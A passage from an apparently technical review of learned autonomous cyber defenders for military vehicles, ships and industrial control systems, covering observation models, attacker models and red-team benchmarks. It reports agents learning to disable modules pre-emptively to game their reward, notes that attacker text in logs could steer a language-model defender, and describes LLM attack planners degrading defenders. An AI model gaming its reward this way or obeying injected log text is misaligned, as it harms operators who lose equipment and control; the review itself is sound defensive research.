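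With no alerts, nearly every episode was a draw, meaning that the machinery stayed uninfected for 50 steps but some nodes were still infected or contained at the end. Contained nodes don't work, so a draw on a real ship could leave the crew without some of its consoles. When every alert arrived, the defenders won in about three steps. That gives two defenders six actions, enough to contain, eradicate and recover two nodes. These episodes therefore mostly test whether the defenders react correctly to the first alerts, more than whether they can fight an infection that has already spread.

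### A defender for each module of a vehicle

Co-Decyber, from the engineering firm Cambridge Consultants, divides the work more finely. *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (Cheah, Stone and colleagues, October 2024) presents it with a simulated convoy of military trucks, in which a person drives the lead vehicle and automated vehicles follow. Each vehicle's modules, such as navigation, engine control and media, exchange messages over a common network. Each module can have its own defensive node, containing one or more agents.

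Each low-level agent handles one kind of response: restricting which messages a module reads or writes, disconnecting a module from the network, blocking messages from a particular address, cutting a module's power, or resetting the navigation module. If a node contains several agents, an aggregation agent above them chooses among their proposals.

Cheah and colleagues considered letting the agents negotiate as equals but chose a hierarchy instead. As equals, each agent would have found out what the others were doing one time step late, possibly too late to prevent a bad action, and the agents would have needed training as a fixed team. With the hierarchy, engineers can reuse a low-level agent in another module and train only the aggregation agent for the new surroundings.

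In the main test, an insider hijacks one module and uses it to send false position messages that divert the lead vehicle, and the convoy with it. In the harder version, blocking these messages is not enough, because the navigation module rejects positions that are far from its current estimate. Once it has accepted the false position, it also rejects the true one. One agent has to cut off the source of the false messages, and another then has to reset the navigation module.

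The attacker is a script that varies in its starting time, its location in the vehicle and the delay before detection. The same script produces the detection messages, so the defender depends on an artificial detector. Cheah and colleagues avoided a learning attacker because they feared that the two sides would specialise in beating each other.

The agents learn from stored experience. The simulator runs with the agents frozen, logs what happens and adds it to a database. Training then uses the database to produce better agents for the next round. The reward depends on the mission. A vehicle earns 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving without it and nothing for failing to arrive.

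Nodes with a single agent that controlled disconnection, power, message permissions or address blocking earned the full 5 points every time. A pair of nodes, one to disconnect modules and one to reset navigation, also succeeded in the harder version, except when the attack came from the first of the two satellite-positioning modules. In that case, the disconnecting agent cut off a distance sensor instead, and the reward was zero.

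The two agents seem to cooperate less than their scores suggest, judging by the published list of their choices. The reset agent resets the navigation module whatever it observes. The disconnecting agent cuts off the media module, one of the possible sources of the attack, even when it has received no alert. Cheah and colleagues had already noticed this behaviour, which they call "pre-blocking". Agents learned to disable a module before the attack could begin, so the other agents had nothing to respond to and learned to do nothing. The reward contained no term for keeping modules available, but the researchers plan to add one.

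Training was also sensitive to the choice of settings. Cheah and colleagues tried 50 combinations at a time, and it was not unusual for only one to give good results. The trained system makes ten decisions a second, which is promising for use on a vehicle's onboard computer, but all the tests were in simulation.

### What the British programme showed and what it announced

The ship and vehicle projects belonged to Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a programme that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded from March 2022 to March 2025. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led its research on defensive concepts. By 2024, the programme's trained defenders had successfully protected networks of up to about 20 nodes. In an early experiment, a PPO defender outscored rules written with a human expert in only about half of the cases, although it coped with a misconfigured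 network that the rules had missed.

One ARCD project did test its defender on physical equipment. The defender, the Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA), provides an initial response to attacks on systems in the field. It analyses alerts, then triggers a containment action or recommends one to an operator who is not a security expert. The team trained it in simulation and tried it against a real attack on a testbed with sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. The programme's published examples cover three stages of the attack. At each stage, VIRA blocked particular connections and left the affected machines running, and the researchers judged the response suitable. These examples show that VIRA can get from alert to suitable action on real equipment, but three are too few to estimate how often it would.

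The programme's best-known claim comes from Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), which announced a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military industrial control system. The announcement does not identify the system, the attack or what the defender could observe, and it gives no number of runs or success rate. Frazer-Nash also led the research. The demonstration may have come from the ship project, which had planned to move its defenders to a test rig with real maritime hardware at about that time, but this is a guess. "Representative" presumably means equipment like that on a military platform, rather than a platform in service. The announcement is reasonable evidence that such a defender has run on industrial control equipment, but it provides no evidence of how well the defender works.

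### Graph networks for changing topologies

Ships and military networks change often because modules fail or units join and leave. An ordinary neural network, like the water-tank defender's, has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it can't handle an added machine.

A graph neural network avoids this limit. It treats each machine as a point in a graph and each connection as a line between two points. Every machine *v* starts with a list of numbers *h*ᵥ that describes its type and any alerts. The network then updates each list using those of the neighbouring machines:

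*h*ᵥ′ = *F*(*h*ᵥ, Σ *G*(*h*ᵤ)), where the sum runs over the neighbours *u* of *v*.

After two rounds, a machine's list reflects the condition of machines up to two connections away. The network applies the same learned functions *F* and *G* to every machine, so it can process 10 machines or 100. It can also use each machine's list to score the possible responses for that machine, so adding a machine also adds the scores for its responses.

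An ARCD project published in 2024 trained a defender of this kind on networks that GPT-4 had generated and security specialists had reviewed. Of the 80 networks, 60 were for training and 20 for testing. The defender saw the whole network except undetected attacker activity. It faced an attacker that trained against it and learned to scan the network, exploit services and read files. Defenders trained on more networks, up to 20, earned higher average rewards on the 20 test networks.

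This is encouraging, though the researchers called their analysis rudimentary. The training and test networks also came from the same language model, so the test networks may have resembled the training ones more than a real network would. A graph network can accept any topology as input but may still respond badly to one unlike those it trained on.

In another ARCD method, agents formed beliefs through social learning, each combining its own evidence with its neighbours' beliefs. A PPO policy then chose actions based on these beliefs. Agents trained on one nine-node network won 93.5 per cent of the time on a different nine-node network, compared with 94.4 per cent for agents trained on that network. On a 50-node network, they won 88.4 per cent of the time. The programme described these as early results that needed checking.

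### Hierarchies, rules and language models

The hierarchy in Co-Decyber arbitrates between responses. A hierarchy can also separate planning from action. An upper policy chooses a task, such as investigating or recovering, and a lower policy decides where and how to do it. This makes learning easier when there are many machines. With 50 machines and four tasks, a single policy has 200 actions to choose from, while a two-level policy chooses one of four tasks and then one of 50 machines. However, if the upper policy chooses the wrong task, a good lower policy can't make up for it.

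Neurosymbolic designs combine learned networks with explicit rules. AICA could be built this way, because Kott and colleagues allow either a trained network or a set of rules for each of the two planning functions. For example, a network could predict what an action will do while a written rule forbids stopping a certain pump. Kott also suggests that the agent fall back on simple condition-and-action rules when there is no time to plan. Explicit rules are attractive in a physical plant because retraining doesn't change them. But they still depend on the agent's estimate of the state, so a rule about a full tank is useless if the agent can't determine the water level.

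A language-model defender is a general-purpose model that receives the alerts and a description of the network as text and writes the next response. It may need no training on the particular network, and it can give operators a written explanation of each choice, although this may not match what determined the choice. It is likely to take longer over each decision than a small policy network. Logs can also contain text the attacker wrote, which the model might treat as instructions. ARCD used a language model to create training networks, and in 2024 was only beginning to explore language models as an alternative to RL for the defender.

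The table compares what the main designs take for granted.

| Design | Division of work | What the defender sees | Attacker | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICA | Separate functions within an agent, with optional teams | All relevant traffic and every protected computer | Adaptive malware, already on board, that hunts the agent | None: a blueprint |
| Ship defenders (IPMSRL) | Two agents with separate views | Alerts, some of which may be lost, and the true state of nodes it acts on | Scripted, targeted or random | Simulation |
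| Co-Decyber | Agents in each module, with an aggregation agent where there are several | Messages from an artificial detector | Scripted, with varied timing and location | Simulation |
| ARCD graph defender | One policy applied across the graph | The whole network except undetected attacker activity | Learns alongside the defender | Simulation |
| ARCD's 2025 demonstration | Not published | Not published | Not published | Representative military control system |

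## What the defender is assumed to see and to know about the attacker

The designs described so far differ most in what the defender can see and what kind of attacker it faces. Researchers must specify both before training, because what the defender can see determines the observation function *O*, and the attacker's behaviour is part of the transition function *P*. If either function is wrong, a defender can score well in simulation and still fail in a real plant.

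### Seeing the whole network

Le and Stadler reviewed earlier research on learned intrusion response in operational technology (OT) and found that most of it lets the defender observe the attacker's actions and progress, which they call unrealistic. Other studies hide part of the state but use an abstract observation model without explaining how to obtain one for a real system. The problem also occurs outside OT. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning (RL) for security and judged that 40 wholly or partly failed to deal with hidden information.

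Full visibility makes the problem much easier, because the defender's policy can work directly from the state without having to estimate it. But the state includes facts that no instrument reports, such as whether an intruder has exploited a host. The defender has to infer this from logs and traffic, while the intruder tries to avoid detection. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) simulates an intruder that spends months spreading through an industrial network and can remove its malware from a machine to make further alerts less likely.

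Mern and colleagues assume that the defender has to infer which of 33 computers the intruder has compromised, but can directly observe whether the intruder has disrupted the process behind any of the 50 programmable logic controllers (PLCs) or destroyed its equipment. Direct observation is plausible for a pump that has stopped, but less so for a small change to a setting, especially if the defender's information about the process comes from the same controllers that the intruder has altered.

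Even a good detector gives a poor view of the state when attacks are rare. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, write the probability of an alert on a machine in one time step as

(1 − μ)*q* + μ(*p* + *q* − *pq*),

where μ is the probability that an attacker is present, *p* the probability that the detector notices the attacker, and *q* the probability of a false alert. Suppose that μ is 0.01, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01. An alert then has a probability of about 0.015, and 0.0099 of that comes from the case with no attacker. Two alerts in three would therefore come from a network that nobody is attacking, and a defender that took every alert as fact would mostly be resetting healthy machines.

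In tests in *The MAL Simulator* (2026), false positive and false negative rates of 1 per cent removed about three-quarters of a trained defender's advantage over doing nothing. The defender averaged −6,501 with perfect alerts and −62,453 with these errors, against about −81,000 for doing nothing. A hand-written heuristic fell just as far. A defender trained with noise did only slightly better with the errors, averaging −60,355, and did worse than the original without them. The error rate applies separately to each step an attacker could take, so a large network can produce many false alerts even at 1 per cent.

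Missed alerts seem to matter less than false ones for a defender that acts on alerts automatically. The ship defenders still won nearly every episode when a quarter of their alerts failed to arrive. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, found that missed compromises had no obvious effect on their results as long as the detector caught at least 75 per cent of them. The comparison is only suggestive because the results come from three different simulators.

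### Measuring what an attack looks like

An observation function can be measured instead of assumed. For the water-tank plant, this means recording how the six packet counts behave in every state and after every response. The 7,500 states and seven responses give 52,500 combinations, and Le and Stadler estimated that each would need about 2,000 observations. That comes to roughly 100 million periods of 30 seconds, or about a century of plant time. They recorded 40,000 periods over 14 days.

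To make do with 40,000 periods of data, Le and Stadler assumed that the counts depend only on the attacker's latest action. They replaced *O*(*o* | *s*, *d*), where *d* is the defender's response, with *O*(*o* | *a*), where *a* is the attacker's action. There are at most 15 attacker actions, so the data include an average of more than 2,600 periods for each. Le and Stadler also varied how the emulated attacker carried out each action, so that the estimate would not depend on a single traffic pattern.

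In the simulator, a reset does not itself affect traffic, but in the emulated plant it cuts a component off until the others learn its new address. This difference may explain part of the defender's higher costs in the emulated plant.

The counts also give the defender no direct evidence of an inactive intruder. In the simplified model, an intruder who holds all three supervisory hosts and does nothing produces the same distribution of counts as no intruder at all. The defender can recognise the compromise only by combining the traffic from the intruder's other actions with its own assumptions about how the intruder behaves.

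Recording a working plant for longer would not supply all the missing information. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, proved for the CAGE-2 benchmark that observations alone cannot reveal the effects of the defender's responses. They constructed two systems that produce identical observations, although cleaning a machine changes the score in only one of them. The designers of a defender therefore need either a model of the system or controlled experiments, in which someone carries out the responses and measures the results. Such experiments are harmless in an emulated plant, but each one would interrupt operations in a working plant.

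### Readings that the attacker has changed

A measured observation function still rests on an assumption that the readings are honest. Research on RL has a standard way to describe what happens when they are not. As *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) sets it out, the adversary replaces the observation *s* with a false one, *ŝ*, but the true state stays the same. A bound ε limits the change to each number in the observation:

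|*s*ᵢ − *ŝ*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*.

The policy chooses its action from the observed state *ŝ*, but the system responds according to its true state *s*. For example, if a tank is 95 per cent full and ε is 5 percentage points, the defender may act on a reading of 90 per cent.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) points out that tampering with observations makes the underlying state partially observable, even if the agent could see all of it before. A belief filter only partly remedies this, because its observation function describes the readings of a sensor that has not been tampered with. The filter therefore treats a false reading as ordinary evidence and can assign more probability to the wrong state.

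Han and colleagues studied this danger in cyber defence by tampering with a defender's training. The defender had to keep an intruder away from a critical server in an emulated network of 100 nodes, while cutting off as few nodes as possible. It could see the whole network, apart from compromises that its detector missed. The intruder could see only a third or a half of the nodes and had no access to the defender's model, so it trained a substitute model to choose which readings to falsify. The defender learned worse responses even though the intruder falsified only a few node readings at a time, making some clean nodes look compromised and some compromised ones look clean.

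The same researchers proposed a countermeasure in which the defender searches for edits to its training records that would undo the suspected tampering, then trains on the edited records. They reported that this reduced the harm and had little effect on training when nobody had tampered with the records. But the method depends on the defender's own estimate of the best response, which earlier tampering may already have distorted.

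A defender that trains in a simulator and then stops learning, like the one for the water tanks, is less exposed to this kind of attack, because an intruder would have to corrupt the recordings on which the simulator is based. But false readings can still mislead it after training. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an adversary who adds limited noise to host and network logs. The noise distorts the apparent connections between events, so a defender that relies on correlations mistakes harmless activity for an attack. Keeping the defender's design secret offers limited protection, because attacks built for one RL algorithm often work on others, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

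Packet counts are especially easy to manipulate, because an intruder can raise them by sending extra traffic, without breaking into a sensor. None of Le and Stadler's three attackers tries to mislead the defender this way, so the results don't show how well the belief filter would work against one that did.

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested false readings on learning agents in a power system. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to keep the readings plausible and their changes small, which limits the damage. However, a suitably restrained attack produced readings that a statistical test could not distinguish from the originals, so checking the readings does not rule out attacks.

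### How a fixed attacker becomes part of the environment

The attacker's place in the model is easier to see with separate symbols for the two sides. Let *d* be the defender's action and *a* the attacker's, and let *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *d*, *a*) be the probability of reaching state *s*′ when they act together. The attacker's strategy is π_A(*a* | *s*), the probability of each attacker action in each state. If that strategy is fixed, averaging over the attacker's choices gives

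*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *d*) = Σₐ π_A(*a* | *s*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *d*, *a*).

The attacker's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. This leaves a single-agent decision problem, which treats an attacker who always goes for the workstation next the same way as a pump that always starts at noon.

Training then searches for the defender policy π_D that minimises the expected total cost E[*J*(π_D, π_A)] for this π_A. If training succeeds, the result is a *best response* to that attacker. The objective includes no other attacker's behaviour, so the policy can exploit any regularity in the script, including ones that no real intruder would share.

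Most scripted attackers are either direct, taking the shortest route to their target, or exploring, taking over much of the network along the way. The best-known examples, B-line and Meander, come from the early CAGE challenges. B-line already knows the network layout and heads straight for the critical server. Meander starts without this knowledge and gains full control of every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Le and Stadler's Opportunistic and Explorative attackers follow the same division.

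Their third script, the "adaptive" attacker, is more demanding because it reacts to resets, but it follows a fixed rule that a best response can exploit. If the attacker always avoids a component after a reset, the defender can use resets to steer it. An intruder who noticed this could stop avoiding those components.

Scripts can also be detailed and partly random. Mern and colleagues use an attacker that may aim to disrupt the process or destroy equipment, and may reach the PLCs through a server or the operators' screens. It has a labour budget of two full-time workers and waits until it controls three computers before moving to the next phase. This variety makes training harder and probably makes the policy less brittle, but the probabilities are fixed and the defender can still learn them.

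In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022) show that a best response to one attacker can do much worse against another. They trained one defender against B-line and another against Meander, in a network of 13 hosts. Scores are negative, and those nearer zero are better. The B-line specialist averaged −10.80 against its own attacker and −61.05 against Meander. The Meander specialist averaged −7.06 against its own attacker and −38.52 against B-line. Both attackers followed scripts and neither learned to counter the defender, so each specialist did worse only because it faced a script it had not trained against.

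McFadden and colleagues repeated the exercise in a fast simulator based on CAGE-2 and added a defender trained against both attackers:

| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against both attackers avoided the worst failures but performed worse against each one than the specialist trained for it. Its average loss against B-line was about twice the B-line specialist's, and against the mixture of attackers it did hardly better than that specialist. McFadden and colleagues note that the papers in their survey left out changes in the behaviour of attackers and other actors more often than any other changing condition.

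The order of moves is also part of *P*. In the same simulator, the score of a defender that had always acted before the attacker in training fell from −17.2 to −72.7 when the attacker acted first. The reverse change lowered the score much less, from −15.8 to −21.0. Real networks have no turns, so a defender that relies on acting first is relying on a feature of the simulator that won't help it against real intruders.

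### Best response and worst-case play

In a game, both sides choose their actions, so the attacker can adapt to the defender. Suppose the attacker can enter through either of two hosts, the defender can protect only one at a time, and the defender loses 10 points if the attacker gets in. If a scripted attacker uses the first host 90 per cent of the time, the defender does best by always protecting that host, with an expected loss of 1 point. If the attacker learns of this and always uses the second host, the loss rises to 10 points.

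A defender who picks a host at random, with equal probability, has an expected cost of 5 whatever the attacker does. This is the *worst-case* or *min-max* strategy, the solution of

min over π_D of max over π_A of E[*J*(π_D, π_A)].

Researchers who work with rewards instead of costs call it max-min. Against the script, it loses 4 more points than the best response, but it removes the risk of losing 10. It also has to be unpredictable here, because an attacker can work around any fixed choice.

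Worst-case play assumes that the attacker's only aim is to maximise the defender's losses. Real attackers have other aims, such as a ransom payment, and prefer to avoid effort and exposure. A general game therefore gives each side its own objective. One standard solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. Researchers have modelled intrusion response as a game since the early 2000s, according to *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024). A general game takes more computation than worst-case play, and the modeller must also assume what the attacker wants and knows.

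Galinkin and colleagues measured how much worse a defender performs when its training assumes too strong an attacker. They simulated ransomware spreading through random networks of 50 machines, and trained the attacker and the defender together. The attacker could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours in the "optimistic" version, and everything the defender saw in the "pessimistic" version. They tested each trained defender against both kinds of attacker, for 500 episodes each.

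The pessimistic defender did worse on average and intervened more heavily. It restored a machine in 41.85 per cent of its actions, compared with 33.4 per cent for the optimistic defender, and never chose to do nothing. Galinkin and colleagues attribute its worse performance to overreaction to false alerts. Restoring carried the largest penalty of any response in their simulator, and in a plant, restoring machines this often could repeatedly stop equipment when nobody is attacking.

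This result counts against careless pessimism more than against worst-case play itself. A min-max strategy has, by definition, the smallest possible worst-case loss, but the pessimistic defender never found one. It limited its losses instead of searching for a way to remove the attacker, and longer training made it worse. Also, an attacker that sees everything does not necessarily make the most damaging choice every time. Each defender still did relatively well in the setting it had trained for, so an operator who expects a well-informed intruder might prefer the pessimistic one.

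Both defenders also did well against a fixed attack algorithm that neither had trained against. Galinkin and colleagues take this as evidence that defenders train better against learning attackers than against scripted ones. The test used only one unfamiliar script, but it suggests that a defender can prepare for a range of attackers without assuming that every attacker is the worst case.

### The attacker model inside the belief

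A belief filter also contains an attacker model, because it predicts the next state with *P*, which includes π_A, before it uses the new reading to correct its estimate. A poor attacker model can therefore make the defender's estimate less accurate despite these corrections.

In the water-tank example, changing the assumed behaviour of the attacker can change what the defender concludes from the same evidence. The probability of an exploited host rose from 0.2 to 0.82 after a suspicious burst of traffic, partly because the defender's model predicted an exploit attempt. If the model instead assumed that this attacker always pauses after scanning, the predicted probabilities before the burst would stay at 0.8 for scanned and 0.2 for exploited. The burst has probability 0.1 if the host is scanned and 0.3 if it is exploited. Multiplying these by the predicted probabilities gives 0.08 and 0.06,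 so the updated probability of an exploited host would be only 0.43.

A wrong attacker model can therefore make the filter misestimate the state and make the policy, which trained against the same attacker, respond badly even to a correct estimate. The problem is worst when the model gives something a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the predicted probability by the likelihood of the reading, so the result is zero whatever the reading is. If the scripted attacker never attacks a certain host, the filter will give zero probability to an intruder holding that host, however suspicious the traffic. In a particle filter, no particle would ever reach that state.

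*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) treats wrong models as normal, because defenders and attackers often start with mistaken ideas about the infrastructure and each other. Le and Stadler did not test their filter against an attacker that didn't follow one of their three scripts.

Mern and colleagues come closer to testing this. Their defender also uses a belief filter, whose probabilities they estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes of a single attacker model against a defender acting at random. They then changed the attacker without retraining anything. The defender still lost no PLCs against an attacker that struck sooner, after taking over fewer machines. When they made the attacker better at hiding its traces, the defender tolerated moderate changes but failed under larger ones.

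So a filter can tolerate some errors about what the attacker will do, as long as the alerts keep correcting its estimates. It is less reliable when the attacker also suppresses the alerts. However, the experiment doesn't isolate how much the filter contributed to the failure. A simple rule that used the same filter was not sensitive to the attacker's better hiding, apparently because it intervened so freely that accurate estimates hardly mattered. That rule lost an average of 5.6 PLCs against the original attacker, while the learned policy lost none.

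### Working out which attacker it is

One reply to these objections is that a defender need not assume a single attacker strategy. Hammar and colleagues make the attacker's strategy part of the hidden state. The belief then covers pairs (*s*, π_A), starting from a prior probability for each strategy, and the filter updates both parts together. Suppose B-line and Meander are equally likely at first, and the defender detects behaviour that has probability 0.1 under B-line and 0.8 under Meander. The probability of Meander rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and the filter's predictions change accordingly.

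This is a sound extension of the theory, but the published scores are weak evidence of how well it identifies attackers. Hammar and colleagues report results for a scenario where the attacker is B-line or Meander with equal probability. Each of their planner's scores in that scenario is within a hundredth of a point of the average of its scores against the two attackers separately. Independent random runs would be unlikely to match so closely, so the researchers probably calculated the mixed scores from the separate ones. If the filter was given the attacker's identity in those separate runs, the mixed scores don't test identification at all.

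Foley and colleagues provide better evidence from a controller trained to choose at every step between the B-line specialist and the Meander specialist, without being told which attacker is present. Its average score across the two attackers was −8.43, compared with −8.41 for a controller that always knew the attacker and −37.6 for one that chose at random. Identifying the attacker therefore recovered almost all of the score lost by choosing at random. However, the controller only had to distinguish between two attackers with different habits, and it had trained on both.

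Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, try to recover the attacker's individual actions on CAGE-2. Their method has three stages:

1. One network looks at two consecutive observations and the defender's action between them, and produces a code for whatever the attacker must have done. A second network tries to predict the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and this code. Training them together forces the code to carry information about the hidden attacker action.
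2. A third network learns to produce the same codes directly. Samaddar and colleagues treat this network as the learned attacker policy.
3. A fourth network translates the codes into named actions, such as scanning or exploiting, with a target host and subnet.

The researchers trained a separate set of networks for each attacker, with 10,000 transitions each. The method correctly identified both the action and its target host 95.28 per cent of the time for B-line and 77.71 per cent for Meander, which chooses hosts more randomly. Without further training, it was 83.83 per cent accurate for an attacker that begins as Meander and switches to B-line at a random moment. It identified the target subnet with more than 95 per cent accuracy in all three cases.

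These results are good for a defender that never sees the attacker's actions in operation, but the method identifies an action only after it has happened, because it needs the observation that follows. A belief filter also needs the probability of the attacker's next move. The final stage of training requires the attacker's true actions as labels, which are available in a simulator but not from a real intruder. Samaddar and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and leave training better defenders with its predictions to future work.

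*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* addresses a more general case, in which both sides start with wrong models and revise them during the game. The defender doesn't need a complete list of attackers in advance, but it can revise its model only after the attacker has done something informative, and in a plant that action may be the one that causes the damage. Samaddar and colleagues' agent still depends on such a list. When it has no learned model for the attacker it faces, it records the observations for later analysis.

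## What happens when the attacker adapts

A defender that identifies its attacker from a list has no prepared response to one that studies the defender and changes its methods. Most of the 2026 experiments with such attackers use the CAGE 4 benchmark, which simulates a military network with several zones. Five cooperating defenders each see only part of what happens. An episode lasts up to 500 steps. The defenders lose 1 to 10 points, depending on the zone and the phase of the mission, whenever the attacker disrupts a machine or an ordinary user's work fails, so scores cannot exceed zero. Defenders that do nothing average about −6,593.

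That last figure is for the attacker script that comes with the benchmark. It tracks its progress on each machine and picks its next action with fixed probabilities.

### A language model trained against each defender

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, trained a language model to propose attack strategies. Each round of training has four stages:

1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack on the defender.
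2. A planner, a fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and proposes several complete strategies.
3. Another model turns each strategy into a program, which attacks the defender in the simulator.
4. Each attack earns a score for what it achieved, and the planner becomes more likely to propose strategies like the better ones.

Only the planner learns, and the defender stays frozen throughout. The last stage resembles PPO, the algorithm behind the water-tank defender, but it needs no critic. It compares each strategy with the others from the same round instead:

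*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where *r*ᵢ is the score of strategy *i*. If four strategies score 2, 4, 4 and 10, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the best one has an advantage of 1.67 and the worst −1.

The finished program can react to events, but its code doesn't change during an episode, so the learning happens between attacks. In CAGE 4, the program changes only the stock attacker's higher-level choices, and the original script still determines the details of each action.

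Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each of four CAGE 4 defenders. Three of the defenders were released policies, and the team retrained the fourth, a graph network, from its public code. The table gives each defender's average score against the stock attacker, an RL attacker without a language model, and the planner before and after training.

| Defender | Stock attacker | RL attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner | Increase in loss, stock to trained |
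|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 | 930% |
| Hierarchical, first version | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 | 541% |
| Hierarchical, second version | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Separate PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 | 903% |

The headline result is an average degradation of 628 per cent. A positive score can fall by only 100 per cent before nothing is left, but a negative score can keep falling. For the graph network, the calculation is

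(2,083.68 − 202.34) / 202.34 = 9.30, or 930 per cent,

which means that the defender lost 10.3 times as many points as before. The 628 per cent is the mean of the four percentages in the table, so on average the loss was about 7.3 times as large.

Large percentage increases from small starting losses raise this average. Comparing the four defenders' total losses instead gives an increase of 376 per cent, because the second hierarchical defender, which was already doing badly, carries more weight. The failure is serious by either measure, but even a loss of 2,084 is less than a third of what a passive defender loses to the stock attacker, so the defenders were probably still doing some good.

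In the second simulator, Cyberwheel, which had a network of 15 machines, the trained planner cut the defender's score from 4,575 to 36. However, that score largely reflects how well the defender misleads the attacker with decoys, machines that exist only to be attacked. An attacker that stopped falling for them would remove much of the score without doing any more damage to real servers. The RL attacker did just as well, cutting the defender's score to −66.

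On CAGE 4, the RL attacker was much weaker. It trained for 4 million steps against each defender, or 8,000 full episodes, but increased the loss by only 36 per cent on average. Against the second hierarchical defender, it did a third as much damage as the stock attacker. So training against a particular defender isn't enough to produce a dangerous attacker, and a defender may survive a learning attacker only because that attacker learned poorly.

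### A hand-written attacker does similar damage

Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker by hand for their audit of CAGE 4, without using learning or automated search. It has the same actions as the stock attacker but focuses more on those that directly lower the defenders' scores. They ran it against the benchmark's two reference defenders, which have public code and trained policies. The score of KEEP, a graph network, fell from −187 against the stock attacker to −1,116 against the new one, and the score of H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical design, fell from −136 to −843.

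These are increases of 496 and 518 per cent by the method Masukawa and colleagues use. H-MARL Expert is also the first hierarchical defender in their table, where the planner, a language model trained specifically to beat it, took its score to −850. Rice and colleagues' own attacker, a short script, did about as much damage, averaging −883 over six runs with different random draws.

The result was different for KEEP, the graph network. The trained planner reduced KEEP's score to −2,084, almost twice the loss that the hand-written attacker caused. The two tests used different copies of KEEP, because Masukawa and colleagues had retrained theirs, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large, since both copies had scored about the same against the stock attacker.

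Part of the 628 per cent therefore comes from a change of objective. The stock attacker isn't designed to maximise anything, and it spends much of its time exploring, even on machines where it could already do harm. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker that concentrates on harm, which required knowing the scoring rules but nothing about how either defender behaves. Masukawa and colleagues also reward their planner for achieving harmful results, so its strategies would differ from the stock attacker's even if it learned nothing about the defender.

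The untrained planner helps to separate the two effects. It caused 65 per cent of the trained planner's extra loss against the first hierarchical defender, but only 16 per cent against the graph network, so training mattered much more against the graph network. Neither percentage isolates the effect of training, because the untrained planner also read logs of earlier attacks on the defender, and its averages leave out attempts whose programs failed to run. A better test would run the strategies a planner learned against one defender against another. If they did equal damage there, the planner would have learned how to attack the network and nothing specific to the defender it trained against.

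Rice and colleagues also tested versions between the stock attacker and their own. Changing only how often the attacker chose each action lowered KEEP's score from −187 to −317. They then changed how the attacker chose its targets, in five steps of increasing strength, which gave scores of −325, −539, −773, −928 and −1,116. The defender did steadily worse as the attacker became less like the one it had trained against.

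But an unfamiliar attacker can also be easier to handle. KEEP lost fewer points against seven of eight other scripts, all from the Trident project, than against the stock attacker, with scores between −99 and −166. Its score against the eighth was −206, slightly worse than against the stock attacker. Several of these scripts concentrate on one part of the network, which may leave the rest undisturbed. Testing a defender against many new attackers therefore reveals little if none of them is designed to do much harm.

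The defenders could have prevented much of the extra loss with responses they already had. Rice and colleagues added a supervisory rule that used perfect information about which machines the attacker held to order restores on them when the responsible defender was free to act. The rule recovered 67 per cent of the extra loss for KEEP and 59 per cent for H-MARL Expert. No real supervisor would have such information, so the result shows only that the defenders failed because of poor judgement or missing information, not because they lacked suitable responses.

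### Red-teaming automated response

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) propose a learning attacker as a stress test for the SOAR platforms that now use AI to choose responses. They tested it against H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4 rather than a commercial platform.

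The attacker combines a language model, which doesn't learn and sets a goal from time to time, with a smaller RL policy that chooses every action in pursuit of that goal. It compromised at least one machine in all 200 test episodes with a general-purpose language model, and in 188 with one specialised in cybersecurity. Letting the language model write notes for itself between episodes made little difference, with 199 and 182 successes respectively.

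Neither level did well alone. Of 14 language models that chose every action themselves, eight never compromised a machine, and the best succeeded in 30 per cent of episodes. RL alone never succeeded, because it settled into repeating one kind of scouting action. Shaikh and colleagues point out that they designed the reward for the two levels together and didn't tune it for RL alone.

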